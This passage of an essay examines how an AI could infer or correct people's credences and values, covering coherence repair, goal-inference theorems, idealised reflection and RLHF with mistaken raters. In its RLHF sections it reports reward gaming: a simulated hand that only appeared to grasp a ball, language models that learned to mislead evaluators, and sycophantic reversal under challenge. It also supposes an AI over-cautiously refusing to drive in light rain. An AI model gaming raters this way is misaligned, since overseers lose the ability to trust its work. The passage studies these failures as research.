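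Repairing incoherent beliefs limits an AI's ability to justify whatever it likes by choosing how to describe it. In the flood example, residents put the chance of a flood at 14%, but the chances they gave for three separate causes added up to 24%. The nearest coherent figures raise the first number by 2.5 percentage points and lower each cause by the same amount, so both totals become 16.5%. A barrier that costs 20 points and prevents a loss of 100 is then not worth building. If the AI splits the flood into ten causes, the repaired total rises only to 18.1%, and it stays below 19% however many causes the AI lists, so listing more never justifies this barrier. But if the barrier cost 17 points, the AI would reject it after asking about three causes and build it after asking about ten.

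The true risk in that example was 10%, so the repair moved the residents' credence in a flood further from the truth. If the three causes are equally likely, the true figure for each is 3.3%, and the repair moved the residents' credence in each closer to it, from 8% to 5.5%. The theorem guarantees that the total error shrinks, but the error in the credence that a particular decision depends on can still grow.

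*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* reports an experiment in which repairing people's judgements invariably made them more accurate. The theorem already leads us to expect roughly that, so the size of the gain matters more. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* found improvements of up to 30% over a simple average of many people's forecasts, but its method also gave more weight to the more coherent forecasters. An AI that serves one patient can repair her credences, but it has no group of forecasters to weight in this way.

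Reweighting works because coherent people tend to know more. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (*Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, 2022) asked novices, occasional players and experts about probabilities in poker. The more coherent groups and individuals were also more accurate, although earlier studies had found no such link. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (*Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, 2025) developed a questionnaire to find good forecasters by testing how well people understand and apply the rules of probability.

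In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed six experiments and found exceptions to the link between coherence and accuracy. In one kind of task, people judged related statements, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Giving coherent judges more weight cut the average error by up to 21% compared with equal weights. In a second kind of task, which required people to combine statistics, it cut the error by up to 38%. But four participants answered 0.5 to every question in the second kind of task. Because their answers were coherent, the method gave them a lot of weight, although they were wrong by about 0.25 on average. Someone who is certain that Aldrin was first and Armstrong wasn't would also be coherent but wrong.

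Adjusting people's probabilities so that they add up therefore removes contradictions but not errors that are consistent with each other. If everyone in a town overestimates the risk of crime and underestimates the risk of fire, but each person's probabilities already add up, the adjustment leaves both errors in place.

### Fitting a model of human error

To remove errors that are consistent with each other, the AI needs to know how people go wrong. It could learn a model of human errors, such as overconfidence and faulty memory, and work backwards from what people say and do to what they would think without those errors. The main obstacle is a 2018 theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann about inferring goals from behaviour.

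Armstrong gives a short version in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. Suppose an observer knows a person's policy $\pi$ completely, including what they would do in situations that never arise. The observer wants to explain it with a reward function $R$, which describes what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which describes how the person turns wants into actions, mistakes included. An explanation fits if $p(R) = \pi$. These explanations all fit:

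- a sensible pair, in which the person has ordinary goals and makes ordinary mistakes
- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a perfectly *anti*-rational planner, which always does the worst thing possible, with the same reward function multiplied by −1
- a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the goals are, with a reward function that never varies

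More observation can't distinguish the four explanations, because they all predict the same behaviour. The usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help much either, because the absurd explanations are at most slightly more complex than the sensible one and may be much simpler. Complexity here is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A program for the sensible explanation can already compute the person's behaviour, and a short addition, the same for every person, turns that behaviour into any of the other three explanations.

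Armstrong illustrates the problem with an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button instead. Perhaps the agent wanted to keep pressing the first button, and the switch acted like forced brain surgery. Perhaps it always wanted to press the second, and the switch released it from an annoying social duty. Or perhaps the switch changed which button it enjoys pressing.

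One commenter thought that the buttons had too little in common with a person to matter for AI, and suggested looking at how people learn. For example, a small child choosing between a cupcake and a cricket might at first eat the cricket and cry, but by the fiftieth time reliably eat the cupcake and smile. If we assume that people learn to do more of what they like, this is good evidence that the child prefers cupcakes. That assumption is weaker than perfect rationality and true of most children. But it is still an assumption about how people turn wants into actions, so it supports Armstrong's point that inference can't begin without one.

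The theorem concerns goals, but a similar argument applies to beliefs, though Armstrong's proof doesn't cover it. Instead of a planner and a reward function, suppose that a person has underlying credences and an error process that turns them into the credences they express. Costello and Watts's model of noisy memory describes one such process. Under its formula, every row below is consistent with a resident putting the chance of a flood at 14%.

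| Underlying credence | Chance of misreading a memory | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0 | 14% |
| 10% | 5% | 14% |
| 0% | 14% | 14% |
| 90% | 95% | 14% |

The last row corresponds to Armstrong's anti-rational planner. This resident has many memories of floods but counts nearly all of them as memories of no flood. The second and fourth rows predict the same answers to every question because each memory is equally likely to count as a flood in both.

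Unlike goals, credences have to obey the laws of probability, and the AI can use this constraint. If it assumes that people's *underlying* credences are coherent, it can rule out the last row. A resident who reads everything backwards would need an underlying credence of about 97% in each of the three separate causes of the flood, and coherent credences can't all be that high. The AI can also estimate how noisy the residents' figures are from how much they disagree. With three causes, an excess of 10 points implies a 5% chance of misreading a memory and an underlying credence of 10%.

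This is better than arithmetic repair, which gave 16.5%, but only because the example assumes that the noisy-memory model is true of these residents. Coherence doesn't rule out an error process that makes people say 14% whatever they actually believe. The AI also can't use coherence to determine whether the residents' errors come from bad memory or from reading too many disaster stories. If the answers were too high because of the stories, the AI would correct them by the wrong amount.

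Knowing what people want can help reveal what they believe. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research that inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about their serves, such as how likely they are to win after serving in a given direction. The researchers could do this because they could safely assume that players want to win the game. Few decisions have such an obvious goal, so an AI may have to infer people's goals and beliefs together.

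Current models also cover only some kinds of error. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains irrational behaviour by imperfect memory and infers what a person has forgotten from what they do. For simplicity, it assumes that the person knows how the problem works, so they may forget which road they took but are never wrong about where a road leads. The AI could instead try to list every known bias, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a list that leaves out an important bias will produce wrong inferences. The paper favours assuming that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. That would exclude the anti-rational explanations, since nobody saves effort by carefully doing the opposite of what they want.

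Demski reports that Armstrong himself is optimistic about inferring human values, because we already know so much about people. The same goes for beliefs. A model of human error needs outside assumptions, some of which are very safe. But the assumptions come from someone's view of how people think, and if that view is the AI's own, $P_{AI}$ determines which parts of $P_H$ count as errors.

### What would survive reflection?

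The AI could predict what credences people would have if they thought carefully, and use those, rather than diagnosing errors from outside. Philosophers have developed this approach for values. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for someone is what they would want their actual self to pursue if they were fully informed and made no mistakes in reasoning. For example, a walker who knew every path would not need a map, but would want their actual self, who doesn't know the paths, to carry one.

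Applying the test literally to beliefs leaves no role for policy alignment. A fully informed patient knows whether the drug works, so her credence is 1 or 0, and an AI that used it would be acting on the truth. The AI therefore has to improve the patient's reasoning without giving her facts beyond those in its own information state. Better reasoning and additional facts are hard to separate. A course in statistics, for example, teaches better reasoning but also teaches facts, such as how often small trials give misleading results.

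Critics of these theories have doubted that the idea of a fully informed person makes sense. David Sobel argued in 1994 that people can't fully appreciate some ways of life without living them, and that living one changes how they respond to another. Someone who has spent years as a monk, for example, can't then find out what a life of parties is like for someone who was never a monk. Beliefs have a similar problem, because a person who has spent years inside a religious community may understand its reasons much better but be unable to weigh them as an outsider would.

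Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that the fully informed person might be so different from the actual one that their opinion carries no special authority. For example, if an AI simulates a patient studying medicine for forty years, the result is a doctor who is effectively a different person. The patient might well trust that doctor more than herself. If she does, the AI can use the doctor's credences as it would any other algorithm she trusts. If she doesn't, it is unclear why the forty years of study should make those credences binding on her.

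David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should idealise people at all. We normally want good conditions for judging because they help us find out something that is true regardless of our judgement, as good light helps us read a clock. If what is good for people depends on their own reactions, there is no independent fact for better conditions to help us find. This objection doesn't apply to beliefs, since a drug works or fails whatever the patient thinks. But if the patient's reflection matters because it brings her closer to the truth, that is also a reason to use the AI's own credences when they are closer still.

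The result of reflection may also depend on the order in which people hear the arguments. Suppose a patient starts with a credence of 0.5 that a drug works. An argument for the drug would multiply her odds by 10, and an argument against it would divide them by 20. If she considers both fairly, her odds become 1 to 2 and her credence 0.33, whichever she hears first. But suppose that, like many people, she stops listening once she feels sure, at a credence above 0.9 or below 0.1. She then ends at 0.91 if she hears the argument for the drug first, and at 0.05 if she hears the argument against it first. The AI gives her the drug in the first case and withholds it in the second, even though both credences result from her reflection.

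An AI could average over both orders, which gives 0.48, or imagine that the patient never stops listening, which gives 0.33. Both methods seem reasonable here, and both lead it to withhold the drug. But each replaces some of the patient's own thinking with a rule someone else chose. With ten arguments, there are more than 3.6 million orders, so the AI would have to predict her reactions to conversations that will never happen. It could also keep only the conclusions she would reach in every order. That is cautious, but on many disputed questions it would leave the AI with no credence to use.

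### People's own standards of correction

Demski later suggested getting the rules from people themselves. In a 2020 research agenda, he called this "learning normativity", meaning learning what people count as correct rather than what they do or want. For example, a program that copies how people write will copy their spelling mistakes. People recognise these as mistakes and correct them, but no authority on correct English is infallible, since dictionaries contain errors and usage changes.

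Such a system would learn from corrections at several levels and treat none of them as beyond question. For example, a patient might tell the AI that her estimate of a risk was too high, and add that she always overestimates risks when frightened. Later she might say that she has been too hard on herself, because her fears about hospitals have usually proved right. The AI would use each remark to revise how it interprets the earlier ones.

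The advantage of this method over the others is that the patient helps decide which of her beliefs are errors. If she says she trusts hospital statistics more than her friends' stories, the AI can discount a credence that rests on such a story without appealing to its own view of the drug. The method also uses information that a single coherent $P_H$ leaves out. A commenter on *Policy Alignment* noted that people often have views about their own conflicting wishes, such as wanting to do something but not wanting anyone to force them to do it. Assuming that people are already coherent wastes that information. Demski agreed, and thought his approach might have better ways to drop the assumption than value learning does.

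But corrections are also behaviour, so the theorem applies to them too. An anti-rational person would correct their good judgements and leave the bad ones alone. The AI has to assume that people's corrections usually move them towards what they accept as right. This assumption is mild, and every child who learns to speak seems to rely on it.

The greater difficulty is that people's standards for judging beliefs conflict and sometimes help sustain irrational beliefs. Someone may hold both that doctors know best and that nobody outside the family deserves trust. A believer in a conspiracy may have a rule that anyone who presents contrary evidence must be part of it. An AI that faithfully follows this person's standards will protect the belief from every correction. The AI may notice and ask why the person rejects the same rule when other people use it. If the person replies that their own case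 is different, the AI can't overrule them using their standards alone.

### A superstition, a badge of loyalty and an unusual prior

The methods differ in how they handle beliefs that most observers would call irrational. For example, a patient might think that an operation has a 5% chance of killing her if it falls on the thirteenth of the month and a 1% chance on any other day. Her credences are coherent, so a method that only corrects incoherence would leave them unchanged. A memory model would explain part of the difference if she vividly remembers one disaster, but it can't by itself establish that dates have no effect on surgery. Careful thought would probably change her mind, and so would applying her own standards if she already says that the fear is silly.

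The AI may be able to set the belief aside without labelling it irrational. Suppose the hospital's records show 100 deaths in 10,000 operations on the thirteenth, whereas the patient's theory predicts 500. If she accepts that records are evidence, then ignoring the date after the AI has seen these records is the better policy by her own original credences. Such a superstition is just a mistaken opinion that evidence can correct. If she remains uneasy afterwards, her distress should count negatively in $U_H$, and the AI might well move the operation by a day if that did no harm.

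It is harder to separate out the irrational part of a belief held out of loyalty. A man whose political party insists that talk of flooding is a hoax might say that his house has a 1% chance of flooding this year, yet pay £300 for insurance that would pay him £10,000 after a flood. If he values every pound equally, the insurance is worth the money only if he puts the chance above 3%. But if he says 1% to show which side he is on, that figure isn't an estimate, so it makes no sense to average it with 3% and get 2%.

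A man might repeat his party's claim that the flood risk is a hoax, yet buy flood insurance. An error model can explain this mismatch in two ways. He may believe the party and buy insurance out of irrational worry, or he may believe in the flood and tell his friends what they want to hear. Reflection may not settle which is true, because a man who would lose his friends by changing his mind has good reason to avoid the arguments. His own standards might help if he admits in private that he doesn't really believe the hoax story, but one of those standards might be that loyal people believe their party.

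The man's insurance is the best evidence of what he believes, since being wrong about it costs him money. An AI deciding whether to protect his house should probably use the belief behind the insurance, and could disregard what he tells his friends because that serves another purpose. But this relies on a theory about when people mean what they say. Some people are at least as sincere in politics as in shopping, and will refuse the insurance and lose the house.

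Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that a dam stands on an unmapped fault. Her colleagues have seen the same data and put the chance at 0.1%. Her credences are coherent, she has heard every argument, she accepts ordinary standards of evidence, and she would change her mind if a survey found solid rock. None of the methods removes her belief, unless the AI's error model counts distance from the majority as an error. Such a model would correct cranks, but it would also have corrected Alfred Wegener when most geologists rejected his theory that the continents move.

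A survey would soon shrink the disagreement. If it detects 95% of faults and never reports one that isn't there, a clear result lowers the engineer's credence in a fault from 20% to about 1.2%. Without time for a survey, neither side has anything left to correct in the other, though her colleagues may still be right that her 20% is far too high. So even when the four methods work perfectly, they don't separate true beliefs from false ones. They leave the person's starting point, or prior, in place, and the prior can matter most to the decision.

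### Is anything in human beliefs "real"?

Even if the irrational part of human beliefs can be separated out, there may be no good reason to bind an AI to the rest. Wei Dai thought there might be nothing "real" in his own credences, and that the answer depended on what probabilities are, which philosophers have long disagreed about.

On some views, a probability is an objective fact. It may be a frequency, such as the share of patients whom a drug helps, or a physical tendency, such as that of a uranium atom to decay within an hour. Others hold that it measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, so two people with the same evidence should have the same credence. Dai gave a stranger example, in which a probability measures how real each possible world is. On any of these views, the engineer and her colleagues can't all be right about the dam. If an AI is better at finding the right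 answer, it has no more reason to adopt the engineer's 20% than to adopt a wrong answer in arithmetic.

Dai would leave the AI to find an objectively correct prior, which assumes that the AI would be good at finding it. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked language models for forecasts about stock returns and calculated how much a trader could be sure to win by betting against them. They found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the question could make it ten times worse. *Latent Coherence* (2026) found better results for the best systems, with two of the seven frontier models it tested coherent to within about 2 percentage points on average. But even perfect coherence wouldn't show that an AI had found the right prior, because by Predd and colleagues' theorem it is compatible with many strange ones.

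On a subjective view, by contrast, a prior is a person's own starting point, and rationality requires only that it be coherent. So the engineer has made no mistake, and her colleagues can't call their 0.1% more rational. An AI that works for her then has more reason to rely on her beliefs, since no other prior is the correct one and hers is at least her own. But that doesn't make her beliefs a good guide. If her past warnings about faults came true far less often than she expected, that is a fact on any view of probability, and she would be wise to take it into account.

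Dai's other possibility was that probabilities express how much someone cares about each possible world. The engineer's 20% would then mean that she cares a good deal about worlds with a fault under the dam, and an AI shouldn't replace that number with its own, just as it shouldn't replace her taste in music. This reading fits well with the fact that preferences alone can't separate credence from caring. It also gives policy alignment its strongest support, because it makes $P_H$ part of what the person values.

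However, it is hard to believe that people's beliefs about dams and operations express how much different possible worlds matter to them. The patient who fears the thirteenth thinks that the surgeon is more likely to make a mistake that day, not that worlds with dangerous dates matter more. Hospital records would change her choice on either reading, but if someone asked her to explain that choice, she would talk about what was going to happen. The reading is more plausible for questions that no evidence could settle, such as how much weight to give to whole universes with different laws, but few everyday decisions depend on those questions.

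So the status of $P_H$ may vary from one belief to another. Credences about drugs and floods can be checked against facts, and people mostly want them corrected. For a small remainder of beliefs, there may be nothing to correct them against. The human's prior would then be binding in far fewer cases than under policy alignment, although a disagreement over a remote possibility can still determine the choice of a large plan.

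Demski replied that a policy chosen using Dai's own credences would have the AI look for philosophical arguments that might change those credences. This works when someone can recognise a good argument when they hear it. But the AI must use Dai's present credences to judge which arguments would be worth following, and he may be confused about that too. If he would be convinced by a bad argument for an objective prior, a policy-aligned AI that didn't know the argument was bad would make the same mistake.

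A patient who is unsure what probability is might try averaging the drug's value under the two views. In the original drug case, giving the drug was worth +8 by the AI's credences and −6 by the patient's. If she thinks it equally likely that the AI's credences are the objectively correct ones and that her own are binding, the average is +1, and the AI gives the drug. If she puts the first possibility at 40%, the average is −0.4, and it doesn't. But that 50% or 40% is also one of her credences, and a patient as confused as Dai has no more reason to trust it than the others.

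## Can mistaken beliefs still tell an AI what people value?

An AI can use a patient's credences to work out what she wants, even though they may be a poor basis for choosing her treatment. As in the earlier example of Ben and the anchovies, knowing what someone believed can reveal what they wanted, even if the belief was false.

### A wrong turning

A driver is going either to the station, which is across the river, or to the park, which is on this side. The AI in her car thinks the two are equally likely. The bridge is closed today, but at the junction she turns onto the bridge road. The table gives the probability of that turn for each destination, and the probability the AI assigns to the station after seeing her turn.

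| What the driver believes | Turn if going to the station | Turn if going to the park | Credence in the station |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is open | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| The bridge is closed | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.14 |

The first figure in the last column comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75.$$

The same turn therefore suggests that the driver wants to go to the station if she hasn't heard about the closure, and to the park if she has. If the AI thinks there is an even chance that she has heard, its credence that she wants to go to the station is 0.61.

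Her mistake even helps the AI. A driver who knew about the closure would probably take the ring road, but many people going to the park take it too, so that turn would raise the AI's credence that the driver was going to the station to only 0.58. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) likewise found that irrational behaviour sometimes makes people's goals harder to infer and sometimes makes them easier to infer.

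Once the AI has used $P_H$ to infer that she wants the station, it can use $P_{AI}$ to choose a route and suggest the ring road. This doesn't settle what the AI should do if she insists that the bridge is open. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises designs in which the AI forms its beliefs independently and infers only people's tastes, because they allow the kind of disagreement seen in the drug case.

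Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman developed methods in 2016 for inferring the preferences of people who have false beliefs or plan inconsistently. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training AI systems with human ratings, describes later work of this kind. Reddy and colleagues (2018) assumed that people make poor choices because they misunderstand how their surroundings work, and estimated that misunderstanding. Gong and Zhang (2020) inferred people's goals and mistaken beliefs together.

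People's beliefs can also change while the AI watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees only the choices of someone still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. The paper first assumes only that the viewer's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the viewer by treating the latest choice as the favourite, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much the viewer likes everything else. A viewer who settles on thrillers might like comedies almost as much or much less, and an AI that had to weigh a comedy against saving £5 would need to know which.

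The observer can learn more from a viewer who continues to choose worse options occasionally, and chooses them less often the worse they are. In the standard model of such behaviour, someone who eventually chooses thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27% values thrillers about 1 unit more than comedies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that simple averages of past choices recover the full set of values in this case. However, the observer has to know how closely the viewer's choices follow their values, which is again an assumption about the person.

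### Ratings of things that didn't happen

AI developers rely on a similar inference in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two outputs of a system, such as two answers to a question, and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each output a score that predicts these choices. The developers then train the system to produce outputs with high scores. In the usual model, the chance that someone prefers output A to output B is

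$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. This assumes that people's choices reflect what the outputs are really like, apart from some noise.

In an early example from 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and raters watched it on video. The hand sometimes stopped between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if it were holding the ball. The raters approved, so the training rewarded the hand for only appearing to grasp it.

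Seven years later, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found something similar in language models that answered questions and wrote programs. The people evaluating the work had too little time or skill to check it properly, and training on their approval taught the models to persuade them even when the work was wrong. When models were instead trained on correctness alone, with programs rewarded only if they passed every test, correctness rose but approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, this training didn't reward good explanations, so evaluators often said they were unsure. Approval was therefore a poor measure of correctness for both kinds of model.

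More recent work suggests that people's mistakes can also spread to a model after training. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models trained to please evaluators learn to treat a request to reconsider as a sign that their first answer was wrong. If so, an operator who challenges a correct decision may cause the model to reverse it. This explanation fits the paper's data, but the researchers couldn't examine the models' internal workings to confirm it.

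Training that rewards whatever raters fail to notice is a small-scale version of the search that finds siren worlds. One remedy is to give raters a better view, and another is to keep the ratings but interpret them differently.

### Scoring what the rater thought she saw

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Leon Lang and Patrick Forré, takes the second approach. If a rater approves because she believes the hand is holding the ball, the AI should attribute her approval to the hand holding the ball, not to what actually happened.

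In their model, a person cares about certain features of what an AI does. Let $w_i$ be how much she likes feature $i$, $f_i$ how strongly the feature is really present, and $b_i$ how strongly she believes it is present. Then

$$\text{rating} = \sum_i b_i w_i, \qquad \text{true value} = \sum_i f_i w_i.$$

The AI has the ratings, the beliefs and the real features. It uses the first equation to find the weights $w_i$, then puts them into the second to find the true value. In the hand example, the person gives a rating of 10 and believes the hand is holding the ball, so the weight for holding it is 10. Since the hand isn't holding the ball, the true value of what it did is 0.

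One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns security holes in computer code. In a simplified version, a rater gives 3 to a program that works but has a hole she doesn't notice. She gives −2 to a second working program because she notices a hole in it. The first rating implies that working code is worth 3, and the second that a hole is worth −5. The AI can then correct the first rating to 3 − 5 = −2. A learner that assumed she had noticed both holes could not explain why her ratings differ by 5, since both programs work and both have a hole.

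Without the second program, the AI would have no idea what a hole is worth to her. A weight of +5 would fit her one rating as well as −5 does, so the AI might conclude that people like security holes. Lang and Forré call what the ratings leave open the ambiguity. Write the beliefs as a table $B$, with a row for each item rated, and the real features as a table $F$, with a row for each thing the AI could do. If $V$ is the set of weights that the AI considers possible from the start, the ambiguity is

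$$\{\,F d \;:\; B d = 0,\; d \in V\,\}.$$

Here $d$ is a change in the weights that leaves every rating the same, and $Fd$ is its effect on the true values. (The definition takes $V$ to be a linear space, so that it also contains the differences between possible weights.) The ambiguity vanishes when no such change affects the value of anything the AI could do. This is guaranteed if every row of $F$ is a linear combination of rows of $B$. If the AI starts with no restrictions on the weights, this condition is also necessary.

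Neither condition requires the beliefs to be true. The rater can keep missing the hole in the first program, as long as she notices one in another program. But if a harmful feature never appears in any rater's beliefs, the AI can't learn what people think of it, however many ratings it gets, unless it can use something it already knows about their values.

In the paper's example, four ratings are enough to work out what a child called Alice values in stories. The stories vary in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. She gives −3 to a story with rule-breaking and a moral, 1 to a non-linear one with a moral, and 0 to a scary one with a moral. She gives 4 to a story with three times as much non-linearity and twice as much moralising as the second. The only weights that fit are −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linearity, 1 for scariness and −1 for morals. If the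 AI already knew that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike morals, it wouldn't need her rating of the scary story.

Nobody has a complete list of the features a real person cares about, let alone a table of her beliefs. Lang and Forré therefore ask when an AI can use a different model in place of the true one. A model *covers* the true model if it can reproduce every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. If a covering model leaves no ambiguity about the person's values, the AI can use it to find them without knowing the true model.

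However, making a model broader can add ambiguity. In another of their examples, a hand moves around a grid of four squares and should press a button. The rater doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored. A model that distinguishes the scene from its mirror image still works if it assumes that both have equal value. Without that assumption, it might reward a press in one and punish the same press in the other. The rater can't tell which of the two she is seeing, so her ratings can't rule this out.

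### Could a language model supply the beliefs?

Lang and Forré suggest using a foundation model, a large general-purpose model like those behind chatbots, as the covering model. Its internal activity would stand in for the real features. The internal activity of a second version, which represents the world as the rater does, would stand in for her beliefs. The AI would find weights that predict the ratings from the second version's activity, then apply those weights to the first version's activity to score what really happened.

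The method works only if the rater's concepts are simple combinations of the model's internal signals. Researchers have found many human concepts in foundation models in roughly this form, which gives the assumption some support. The AI doesn't need to identify the combinations, so the method avoids part of the translation problem that Demski and Wentworth discuss. But it can't help if the model has no counterpart for something a person values.

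The harder part is getting a model to share the rater's mistakes. This is easiest when the rater lacks information, as with the hand hidden from one side. Developers can then show the reward model only the video that the rater saw, and later let it score the full record. If the rater has all the information but doesn't understand it, Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they tested none of it. They also warn that a model could imitate a rater's answers without its internal activity coming to reflect her beliefs, because models sometimes represent the truth internally while stating something false.

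The proposal gives a reason to think developers could use flawed ratings without first listing everything people believe. But it provides no evidence that current models represent human misunderstandings accurately enough, and the theorems require an exact representation. Lang and Forré leave a theory of approximate models to future work.

### Beliefs about what the AI can do

Raters also have beliefs about how capable an AI is. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who watches the car drive perfectly along the cliff may prefer the short road. But if the trained car is clumsier than she expected, it may go over the edge.

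The paper proposes that people judge each step by how well they think the AI will do afterwards. In its simplest example, a safe option is worth 0, and a risky one leads to a second choice, where the AI either gains 10 or loses 10. A rater should prefer the risky option only if she thinks the AI is more than 50% likely to make the better second choice.

To test whether real raters think this way, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive safely and overtake a slower vehicle. A second group watched it drift between lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. After excluding people who failed attention checks and evening out the groups, the researchers had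 46 people in each.

People who saw the car crashing preferred cautious driving more than people who saw it driving well (p = 0.015, corrected for multiple comparisons). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. The group that saw no introductory video didn't differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The study therefore supports the claim that beliefs about ability can change preferences, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is in ordinary rating work.

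An AI that infers people's values from their choices can get those values wrong if it misjudges their beliefs. Suppose a rater values the time saved by a faster route at 1 point but chooses the slower route. If she thinks the car has a 2% chance of crashing on the faster route, her choice implies that she considers a crash worse than losing 50 points. If the AI wrongly assumes that she puts the chance at 0.1%, it will conclude that she considers a crash worse than losing 1,000 points, and it may then refuse to drive in light rain.

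The researchers also simulated raters in a grid with a goal worth 200 points, two cliffs with a 200-point penalty, and a small penalty for each step. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the rater might or might not know how often. The table gives the average score after training.

| Share of random moves | Rater knows the share | Rater assumes no random moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 | 7.9 |
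| 10% | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 30% | −3.7 | −4.1 |
| 50% | −7.4 | −8.5 |

When the agent was very clumsy, overestimating its ability did harm because the agent learned to walk close to the cliffs. But at 10% clumsiness, raters who wrongly assumed the agent was perfect produced a better result than raters who knew its true ability. Accurate beliefs about an agent's ability are therefore usually, but not always, the most useful for training.

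The paper also proves a limit on the damage. Suppose the rater misjudges the long-run value of one action by $\delta$, compared with the beliefs that would have led to the best trained agent. Then the agent's expected total reward falls by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight that the agent gives to each step relative to the one before. With $\delta$ = 2, the loss is at most 20 if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and at most 200 if it is 0.99. A small misjudgement can therefore be costly for an agent that plans far ahead. The proof assumes that raters compare single steps without any noise, and that training respects every preference they give. Real RLHF meets neither condition, so the bound is mainly a guide to how the loss might grow.

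Dandekar and colleagues recommend correcting raters' beliefs, for example by telling them about the system's known limitations or regularly showing them its latest version. When developers know the facts and can explain them, this seems better than modelling mistaken beliefs. Correcting beliefs won't help when raters can't follow the explanation, which is the situation Lang and Forré have in mind.

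### When the model of the person is wrong

All these methods depend on a model of how people turn values and beliefs into behaviour. In her talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) said that the usual model, which treats people as rational apart from noise, is useful but "completely wrong". She also warned that a tiny error in just the right place can have a catastrophic effect on the values an AI infers.

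*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) supports this warning by proving that arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred values. This can happen when an action is rare. Suppose 2% of people going to the station would drive down a road that they know is closed, compared with 0.5% of people going to the park. If the two destinations were equally likely beforehand, someone who does so is 80% likely to be going to the station. An AI that puts the 2% figure at 0.1% is wrong by less than two percentage points, but it will conclude that the station is only 17% likely.

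More hopefully, the 2022 paper also shows that a better model of people guarantees better inferred values if human behaviour is "log-concave" in those values. Roughly, this means that as we vary the values we attribute to someone, the probability of what they did rises to a single peak and then falls. Dragan said this is almost true of people, but probably not quite. In the paper's experiments, which covered several biases and environments, the inferred values consistently improved as the model came closer to real behaviour. So improving these models seems worthwhile, even though not every improvement is guaranteed to help.

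The type of mistake matters more than its size. In *Human irrationality*, wrongly assuming that people were noisily rational made the inference much worse than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward because a larger one is out of sight. An AI that assumes they can see both will infer that the larger reward isn't worth much more to them. As with the driver, the AI gets the person's goal wrong because it is wrong about what they knew.

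Some errors do less harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the objective, or acts more randomly than the AI assumes, the values the AI learns carry over to new settings about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour would. But the proof assumes that values close to the true ones can explain what the demonstrator does, and a driver with a false belief about a bridge may act as if she had quite different values. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) traces how an inexact model of the environment leads to wrong beliefs about what happened, and then to errors in the learned values. It bounds those errors by assuming that values are a weighted sum of features.

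More ratings don't necessarily help. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models raters who can't examine everything closely. The strength of a rater's preference depends on the real difference in value between two answers multiplied by the attention she gives it. A difference of 0.2 with full attention and a difference of 4 with one-twentieth of the attention both produce a 55% vote for the better answer. The usual model treats both as near-ties, although in the second case raters may have missed a serious fault.

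Xing shows that this can even reverse a ranking. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A's advantages are hard to see. Raters prefer A to B 52% of the time, A to C 52% and B to C 62%, so the majority is right about every pair. But if each pair comes up equally often, the standard method ranks the answers by the sum of their win rates. This is 1.04 for A and 1.10 for B, so the method puts B first, however many ratings it has.

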